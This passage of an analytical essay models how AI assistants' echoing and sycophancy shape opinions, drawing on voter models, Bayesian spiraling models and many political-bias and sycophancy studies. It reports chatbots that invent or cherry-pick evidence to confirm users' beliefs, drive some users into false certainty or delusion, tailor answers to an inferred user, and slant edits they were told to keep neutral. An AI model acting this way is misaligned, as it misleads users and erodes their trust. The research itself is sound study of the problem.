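Answers that agree with the user's present view change nobody's mind, so they can be left out of the count. Suppose 30% of answers repeat an old view, 10% give the answer everyone gets, and 60% agree with what the resident thinks now. The echo share σ is then 30/40, or 0.75. If she consults the assistant in a fifth of her updates, its effective weight falls to about 0.09, and the camps would need a σ of 0.92.

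### When the other answers are balanced

Now suppose that the answers that don't echo the user have no common direction, and push people towards closure as often as against it. In the voter model these answers are coin tosses. The two averages become (1 − λ)m + λσ and (1 − λ)m − λσ, and m settles at

m = σ(2p − 1)

When the records are evenly split, m is zero and each camp leans towards its own side for any σ above zero, but the lean is weaker when σ is smaller. At λ = 0.2, members of a camp hold its opinion 60% of the time if the assistant always echoes them, and 55% of the time if it echoes them in half its answers. Echoing in only half the answers also makes the camps take four times as long to separate, because the splitting time is 1/(λσ)².

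Balanced answers therefore weaken the camps without bringing them together. At λ = 0.2, a town with evenly split records keeps its two camps if half the answers are balanced, but loses them if a fifth give everyone the same opinion. (If a balanced answer simply leaves a resident's mind unchanged, it drops out of the count, as a refusal does.)

When opinions lie on a continuous scale, balance can look more like agreement. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which people in like-minded groups reinforced one another's views and drifted away from the middle, and a language model instructed to be neutral drew them back. The voter model has no middle position, so the nearest equivalent is people switching sides more often.

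### Whether assistants share a default answer

No published study appears to have measured σ for a deployed assistant. There is better evidence on whether a common answer exists, and current models tend to lean the same way on political questions.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models two political questionnaires and 1,540 Pew survey questions. All six leaned left on both questionnaires and on the Pew questions. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the Pew questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports that Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models and found that 25 fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political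 Compass test. *Auditing Political Alignment* also cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

Two models can both side with Democrats on three quarters of questions and still differ on many of them, so a shared lean does not mean shared answers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues compared models issue by issue before the 2026 Swedish election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a blog post, and collected 148,302 texts from six models. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the issues. ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but after correction for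 multiple comparisons no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

These answers went to unidentified users, and a model may answer differently when it has information about its user. In Törnberg and Schimmel's tests, the lean reversed when the asker identified as a conservative Republican. The default lean may also partly reflect an assumption about who is asking. When asked what an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the answer that Democrats prefer in 75% of cases. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu likewise found that ChatGPT's answers to an account with no stored views most resembled those it gave to the left-leaning persona.

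How much an assistant echoes the user also depends on the subject. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems, in which users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every user. On abortion, GPT adapted to each user's side, Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adopting their view, and hardly ever answered anyone else.

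In the voter model, these would be four different sources on the same question, and a single model, GPT, would be a common source on climate and an echo on abortion. The echo reflected politics the user had just revealed, so it counts towards σ only if it persists after the user changes their mind. A single echo share for "AI assistants" would hide these differences. There is no evidence on whether models have a default answer on a local matter such as the street.

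### The same words or the same opinions

If assistants pull people towards common answers, texts written with their help should become more alike. Several studies have looked for this effect, but people can use similar wording or arguments without holding similar opinions, and only similar opinions change m.

Wording is the easiest thing to homogenise. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle had become more alike in its literal text, but he found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Even wording does not always become more similar. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put a good deal of generated text into their essays, yet the essays did not become more alike.

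Models' arguments overlap much more than people's. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared short essays that 1,039 people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility, while two of the nine human writers made roughly that case.

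When the 97 debates with two clear sides are pooled, the sides taken look much less different, with 56.1% of the models' essays supporting the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human ones. Pooling can hide agreement within each debate. If every model supported closing the street and opposed a new car park, the pooled figure would be 50% despite complete agreement on both questions. The models probably agree on sides within a debate far more than the pooled figures suggest, because they nearly always share their main arguments, and two essays with the same main argument usually take the same side.

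An assistant can also echo a user's position while giving everyone the same reasons for it. Kim, Chang and colleagues gave models each human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. Among essays that shared a main argument, a single model writing for different people produced unique supporting points 18.4% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. If supporters of closure all learn the same three arguments from their assistants, m does not change.

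Models wrote these essays alone, but people can reject what a model writes. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that they seldom do. In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political proposals, received an AI-written paragraph based on what they had said, and could edit it until it reflected their view. They edited it 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers then rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs were significantly more alike on 22 of 29 measures, including how confident the writer seemed, but they made the writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale.

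Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found movement in the opposite direction, toward neutrality. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 access to a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who had the chatbot write much of their essay than in the group without AI. People who used it lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays similar to those written without it. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with.

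The two results may differ because the model in the British study always received the writer's position and could strengthen it. Someone who asks for a whole essay on money and happiness may give the model no position to follow, so it supplies its own. If this explains the difference, the echo share depends partly on how much of an opinion users bring to the conversation.

Having a finished draft does not fully protect a writer, though. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. This sometimes happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

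None of these experiments tested whether the writers' own opinions converged afterwards. The convergence of choices that Conlon and Schwardmann measured is closer to the model's definition of consensus, but it came from conversations, not from writing. Writing assistance might still influence opinion by changing which ideas people consider, which is why *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes AI writing assistants as agenda-setters.

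### When AI rewrites what people say to each other

People who never use an assistant may still read posts that other people's assistants have edited. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if those edits have a consistent slant. The researchers asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies had largely similar biases.

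Their mathematical model represents opinions as numbers from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight s for stubbornness, and the opinions she perceives in her neighbours' posts, with weight 1 − s. In the simplest version, AI edits every post and turns an underlying opinion x into

(1 − g)x + gν

where ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral and g is how strongly it pulls posts towards that point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, much like a zealot in the voter model.

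If everyone is equally stubborn and people's influence on one another is balanced, the paper's result for the long-run average opinion can be written as

[s x̄₀ + (1 − s)gν] / [s + (1 − s)g]

where x̄₀ is the average original opinion. Suppose a town starts at 0.4, slightly against closure, and the AI's neutral point is 0.8. With g = 0.05, a single round of editing moves the average post by only 0.02. With s = 0.1, the town's average opinion eventually reaches about 0.52, a shift six times as large. People adjust to the edited posts, write new posts from their adjusted opinions, and the AI edits those too. Original opinions limit the process, and if nobody gave them any weight, the town would move all the way to 0.8.

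The researchers also simulated a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, estimating the AI's bias from edits made by Google's Gemma 3. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when original opinions were nearly balanced and the AI favoured the minority.

This amplification depends on opinions that vary by degree, which the voter model leaves out. In that model, an edit would matter only if it reversed a post's side or made it neutral. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded posts that changed sides from their main analysis because they considered users unlikely to share them. The bias is also measured in units of a classifier's confidence that a text is in favour, so some of it may reflect clearer wording rather than a stronger opinion.

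Platforms can influence the direction of the bias. In X's "Explain this post" feature, Grok adds context to posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's statements supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life ones more than half the time. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

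### When each camp has its own assistant

The AI in that model is the same for everyone and never learns from its users. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a theoretical paper about language, treats both as choices developers make in how they deploy an AI. If people choose assistants based on their politics and each assistant learns from its own users, each political camp may get its own common answer. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral" in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*.

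People do sort themselves by politics to some extent. In a companion experiment, 1,884 Americans judged the output of four AI systems and then chose one to use. Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans to choose Grok. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in a later one that paid people for accuracy, and 71% returned to a model they had preferred before. Sorting can be much stronger when the political difference is explicit. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) reports that, given a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

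To test whether feedback makes models diverge, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated preferences based on Pew surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and the other's was 90% Republican. On 160 new questions with large partisan gaps, the two copies chose different answers 41% of the time for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the differences on average followed the parties' preferences. The researchers used the 90/10 split, which is far more extreme than the sorting in the choice experiment, to show that the effect can occur.

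The researchers then simulated both processes together. Each of 5,000 users had a fixed political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), with half the users centred on −0.4 and half on +0.4. Four models started near zero, with small random differences. At each of 100 steps, every user chose a model, with a preference for those closer to her own position, and gave feedback that reflected her politics. Each model then changed its position z by

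η(f − z) − rz

where f is the average feedback from its own users, η = 0.05 is how fast it learns from them and r = 0.01 is how strongly the developer pulls it back to neutral. The initial differences grew, and their order mostly survived: the models' first and last positions correlated at 0.974. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that it no longer came from each model's own users, the divergence almost disappeared.

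The result depends heavily on α, the strength of users' preference for a politically close model. A rough calculation shows where the changeover lies. Users are on average about 0.41 from neutral, so if one model stands a small distance z to the right of the others, its audience leans right by about 0.41αz. With the values above, the model moves further right only if

0.05(0.41αz − z) > 0.01z

or α greater than about 2.9. Törnberg and colleagues derive four possible values from the choice experiment, ranging from 1.0 to 4.0 according to which task they use and how different the models seemed to users. Their main simulation uses 4.0, and the other three values are all below 2.1. Users' habit of returning to the same model could make up some of the difference, and the paper itself concludes that the evidence is compatible with either outcome.

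Users in the simulation never change their opinions, so it shows only assistants drifting apart. The effect on the town also depends on λ. Suppose one assistant always favours closure and another always opposes it, and that 60% of one political group and 40% of the other use the first, the same 20-point gap as in the paid task. Support for closure would then differ between the groups by λ times this gap, or two percentage points at λ = 0.1. The difference would persist in a town of any size, as it does with fixed identity labels, but few people would notice it.

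Stronger sorting would widen it, and so would assistants that adapt to each user within an already sorted audience. Developers can counter sorting by combining feedback from different groups. In a small test with one run per condition, Törnberg and colleagues found that fully pooling the feedback reduced the share of questions on which two models differed from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling feedback within one company would not be enough if supporters and opponents of closure used different companies' assistants.

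Sorting can have the same effect as an assistant that remembers old opinions. If a resident turns against closure but keeps using the assistant she chose when she supported it, the assistant will still give her the supporters' answer, even though it has stored nothing about her.

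## Opinions that grow stronger rather than switch sides

The voter model leaves out how extreme an opinion is, so an assistant that agrees with a resident's present view cannot change her opinion in the model. In reality, each conversation may make her a little surer of that view.

To show opinions growing stronger, a model must also represent degrees of belief and treat each confirmation as a little evidence, so that repeated confirmations add up. Researchers usually track the odds a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that closure would hurt the shops gives odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. If she then hears something that is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because equally strong pieces of evidence move it by equal steps.

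### How a careful reasoner can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use graded beliefs to study how people can become certain of something outlandish through long conversations with chatbots. They describe an accountant who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and they cite almost 300 documented cases of this kind.

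The user in their model is an ideal Bayesian, who weighs evidence as probability theory prescribes, given what she believes about its source. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states one of them, with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. With probability 1 − π it picks a fact at random and reports it honestly. With probability π it gives whichever answer best supports what she just said, inventing one if necessary. She assumes every answer is an honest report of a randomly picked fact.

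Each answer multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5. To become 99% sure of the false claim, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral, she has to hear twelve more false answers than true ones. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an honest chatbot (π = 0), users very rarely became that sure, and the rules imply a chance below 1%. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1. It reached 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot only repeats the user's own guesses, so she is as likely to end up certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

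A user can become 99% sure of the false claim without staying that sure. When she is nearly sure of it, she states it almost every time, so the next answer supports it with probability π + 0.4(1 − π). This is more than one half only if π is above one sixth, or about 17%. Below that, bad luck can take her past 99%, but the honest answers eventually bring her back.

A chatbot that never invents anything can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. It can support the false claim unless both its facts point to the truth, so it can do this 64% of the time. The same calculation gives a threshold of 42%. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them.

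Chandra and colleagues also tried warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts with no idea how sycophantic it is and estimates this from the conversation. The warning greatly reduced the rate of spirals. With a chatbot that could invent answers, the rate was still significantly higher than with an honest one for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell at higher values because heavy flattery is easy to notice. The chatbot that only selected true facts was more dangerous to the warned user than the one that could invent answers, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

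These numbers are not based on real conversations. Chandra and colleagues say they set the parameters arbitrarily, at values they considered plausible. For π, they cite a range of 50% to 70% from the SycEval tests as an order of magnitude, but those tests also counted models that gave way to a user who was right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that models went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures π, which is how often a chatbot picks its evidence to please the user.

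The simulated chatbot also has no memory. *Technological folie à deux* describes how a user and a real chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs. The chatbot's answers depend on what the user has said so far, and sometimes on stored memories, so its replies can grow more paranoid as the user's messages do.

### The own-history source returns

At π = 1, this model follows the same rule as De Marzo and colleagues' own-history source, described earlier, with c = 1.5 and a source weight λ of 1. Let n be the number of answers the user has heard for a claim minus the number against it. She states the claim with probability 1.5ⁿ/(1 + 1.5ⁿ), the chatbot confirms whatever she states, and n moves one step in that direction. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, the score represents a record kept by the source, while here it represents the strength of the user's belief.

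The thresholds also match. Honest answers give the true opinion 60% of the time, as random neighbours would in a town where 60% of people hold it, so the magnetisation m is 0.2. The critical magnetisation λ/(1 − λ) equals 0.2 when λ is one sixth.

An assistant that only agrees with a user's present view can therefore have the same effect as one that remembers her past views, because a graded belief already reflects what she heard earlier. Suppose a resident consults such an assistant for a share λ of her updates and hears a random neighbour for the rest. She treats every update as equal evidence and passes on to others whatever she heard last. This is equivalent to De Marzo and colleagues' model and has the same critical size. If each confirmation counts for little, so that c is close to 1, the assistant is equivalent to their slow-learning source, for which the critical size can be enormous.

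How much an assistant's agreement strengthens people's opinions depends on whether they treat it as evidence. A resident who realises that the assistant would have agreed with any opinion has no reason to become surer, and its agreement has no more effect than in the plain voter model.

### Evidence chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about a chatbot that takes the user's hypothesis as given and produces examples that would be typical if it were true. The user thinks they are a fair sample of the world. Write p(h) for her confidence in a hypothesis h before an answer, and average over the hypotheses she might state and the examples she might get. Her expected confidence afterwards is

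E[p(h | answer)] = p(h)

We can see why from the earlier numbers. A resident who is 60% sure that closure would hurt the shops states this view 60% of the time and the opposite view otherwise. If the examples fit the stated view 60% of the time, the chance that she hears an example of harm is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Her confidence rises to 69.2% if she does and falls to 50% if she doesn't. The average is still 60%.

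On average, a population of users gets no closer to the truth, yet each user moves towards certainty. Of the residents who start 60% sure that the shops would suffer, 60% end up convinced that they would and 40% end up convinced that they would not. This resembles the plain voter model, in which every run ends in unanimity even though the average of m never changes.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a classic puzzle. All participants first saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, for three rounds. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose the later sequences.

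| How the chatbot chose the sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 when the sequences contradicted it. People shown random sequences found the rule far more often than those using the ordinary chatbot, but the difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting sequences was not statistically significant. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

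Participants did as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses, but flattery may not be the reason. A model asked for another example may offer 8-10-12 because it is the obvious continuation, whatever the participant has guessed. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and validating, with no instructions about sequences. This group found the rule 11.8% of the time, so a warm manner did not make people do worse than they did with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes besides training on approval. They also note that the puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and that political beliefs may be harder to shift.

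### Two resting points for one belief

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the same feedback with a differential equation. H is the log-odds of a false belief, so it is zero for a user who is undecided and positive for one who leans towards the falsehood. If she has no prior tendency either way,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the assistant echoes her and how much she likes flattery, so the push disappears if either is zero. The second term pulls her back towards indecision at a rate set by r.

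When a is below 2r, the pull dominates and every belief fades to indecision. Above 2r, indecision becomes unstable and two stable beliefs appear, one on either side of it, which can be quite mild. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The user settles at 68% confidence in one of the two claims when a = 1.1, 83% when a = 1.5, and 90% when a = 2. Reaching the 99% that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic takes a gain of nearly 11. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a lasting lean, but it produces a delusion only if the feedback is much stronger than the threshold requires.

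A small inclination towards the truth does a good deal to prevent a stable false belief. If the user would settle at 60% confidence in the true claim without an assistant (rates of 0.6 towards truth and 0.4 towards falsehood), the equation has a stable false belief only when a is above about 1.68.

Outside evidence adds a constant push towards the truth, and Ghosh and colleagues show that a strong enough push can overturn a false belief. If the assistant selects sources to suit the user, the evidence instead pushes her towards whatever she already believes, which in effect increases a. Giving more weight to cited sources then leaves her worse off.

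### When users also influence one another

In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti put such users in a social network. Each person's H also moves towards the H of her contacts, at a rate J per contact. A few people at the best-connected points, whom the paper calls teachers, ignore everyone else and move steadily towards the truth. With ω for the share of connections that lead to teachers and k for the average number of contacts, the network can be stuck in a false state and then tip out of it suddenly only if

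C = (a − Jkω) / (2√(r₁r₂)) ≥ 1

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates towards the false and the true belief. When C is at least 1, the paper gives a formula for the time until the network tips, and simulations agree with it well, except when conformity is weak or people's contacts form tight clusters. (The settings of the paper's main illustration, a = 1, r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.4, give C below 0.9. Average belief in that case has only one resting point, which the teachers gradually drag towards the truth.)

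The paper is about how to rescue a misled population, but its equations also cover whether a population divides. Without teachers, contacts who already agree exert no pull on each other, so the whole town can settle on one side once a exceeds 2r. Two equal camps are harder to sustain, because half of everyone's contacts pull the other way. With r = 0.5, J = 0.1 and six contacts each, the camps are stable only if a is above about 1.9. At a = 1.5, assistants that only agree with their users would produce both consensus and more extreme opinions, with all the residents ending up on the same side, 83% sure of it.

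### How these thresholds compare with N_c

| Model | What happens above the threshold | Threshold | Effect of population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | A population starting from an even split keeps two camps | N_c = (1 − λ)²/λ⁶ for λ below 1/2 | A larger population needs a smaller λ |
| Chandra and colleagues, inventing chatbot | False certainty sustains itself | π = 17% | None |
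| Chandra and colleagues, truthful chatbot | False certainty sustains itself | π = 42% | None |
| Ghosh and colleagues, no prior tendency | A single user has two stable beliefs | a = 2r | None |

The critical size N_c depends on people copying one another. A lone user with a chatbot has nobody else to copy, so population size does not matter. In the network model, a larger N makes the formula for the tipping time more accurate but does not change the threshold. A weak own-history source can divide only a very large population, whereas a sycophantic assistant could in principle make a single person extreme.

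None of the thresholds comes from a fit to data. Surveys and persuasion experiments give a rough range for λ. The figure for π is borrowed from SycEval, and the 60% reliability of each fact is a convenient choice. Ghosh and colleagues picked a, r, J and the speed of the teachers for illustration, and nobody has measured them in users. The 17% and 42% would shift if the facts were more or less reliable. The models show that agreement can produce false certainty in someone who reasons well, but experiments are needed to measure how much this happens.

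### Three experiments on political attitudes

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested how agreement affects political attitudes, with 3,285 participants and four topics. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot was instructed to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another's, while a third group discussed gun control with the default GPT-4o. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

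Iyer reports that chatbots instructed to be sycophantic made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. Chatbots instructed to disagree made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the study as finding "no effect of standard models", and say that even the prompted models shifted attitudes only sometimes. The null result doesn't prove that standard models have no effect, but they are the ones people mostly use, so the 2.68 points describe what a chatbot can do under instruction rather than what assistants are doing now.

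The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the sycophantic one ended up more extreme than those who had talked to the disagreeable one. When the chatbots only validated or only disagreed, the two groups showed no difference in extremity. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit the opinion models in which selected evidence makes views more extreme, though comparing two slanted chatbots can't show how much of the gap came from each.

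Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They resemble Chandra and colleagues' unwarned user more than the warned one, and they do not seem to have discounted flattery as Conlon and Schwardmann's theory requires. If people correct for ordinary amounts of flattery but not unusual ones, that would explain why standard models had no detectable effect and heavily prompted ones did.

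One conversation has a small effect, and how far repeated conversations could build on it depends on how quickly it fades. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly the rate in the persuasion experiments with GPT-4o, monthly conversations on the same topic would add at most about 4.5 points in the long run, and weekly ones at most about 14. This assumes that each conversation has the full effect of the first, and that the assistant is as sycophantic as the prompted ones.

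We can learn little about delusional spirals from these averages. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a moderately sycophantic chatbot leads most users to the truth but leaves a few confident in something false. The convergence Conlon and Schwardmann measured is compatible with that, because a study of 1,500 people making short, separate decisions would not detect something that happens to one user in a thousand after weeks of conversation.

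### Political discussion after ChatGPT's launch

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from outside the laboratory in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They studied 6.88 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Using a difference-in-differences design, they measured how comments changed between the three months before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and the three months after, then subtracted the change across the same date a year earlier.

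A comment's slant runs from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), depending on whether its phrases are more typical of Democrats or Republicans in the 2021 Congressional Record. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved about 0.003 toward the liberal end, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved about 0.003 toward the conservative end. Most comments score very close to zero, so even a shift this small would take a comment from the middle of its side's range into the most extreme 30%. Hostility fell by about 0.004 from an average of 0.504, and toxicity by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173.

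Wang and colleagues attribute the sharper slant to how AI-assisted replies follow the post they answer. These replies moved further than others from the writer's usual slant towards that of the post. This strengthened shared positions between allies more than it softened disagreement between opponents. Hostility fell in both kinds of exchange, and also among comments the researchers classed as human.

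That classification is weak because nobody knows which comments people wrote with AI. The researchers labelled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments with the lowest scores from an automatic detector. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although three of the four periods in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. The measure of slant is also weak, because a reply that restates a post in order to dispute it uses the post's phrases and may seem to agree with it.

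The causal claim assumes that, without ChatGPT, the change from autumn 2022 to the following winter would have matched the change a year earlier. Tests with false launch dates showed no similar shift in slant, which counts against the midterm elections as the cause. These tests can't rule out the effects of events after the launch, such as a congressional committee's criminal referral of Donald Trump in December. The elections remain a plausible explanation for the drop in hostility, since tempers may have cooled when the campaign ended, and there had been no such campaign the year before.

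The choice of dates may also have produced part of the shift in slant. Wang and colleagues classed authors as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to December 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year. A moderate who happened to use several Democratic phrases that autumn would count as liberal, and when she returned to her usual vocabulary in the winter, the liberal group would seem to move towards the centre. In the ChatGPT year, both periods came long after the classification, so there was no such movement. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the ChatGPT year's then makes liberals look more liberal and conservatives more conservative, even if nobody changed.

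This distortion would be largest for people with few comments, whose averages are least reliable. The shift among liberals was about four times as large for less active authors as for active ones. Wang and colleagues instead attribute this difference to less active authors relying more on AI, and those authors' comments did become longer and more predictable after the launch. The comparison between AI-assisted and other replies does not depend on these dates, so it is better evidence than the overall shift if the detector works.

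Wang and colleagues state that their results concern what people posted, not what they believed. If the finding about replies is right, the assistants were echoing the person their user was answering as well as the user. In the voter model, that amounts to copying another person, which tends to move a mixed town toward agreement. But on a forum where people mostly answer their allies, it makes each side's posts more typical of that side.
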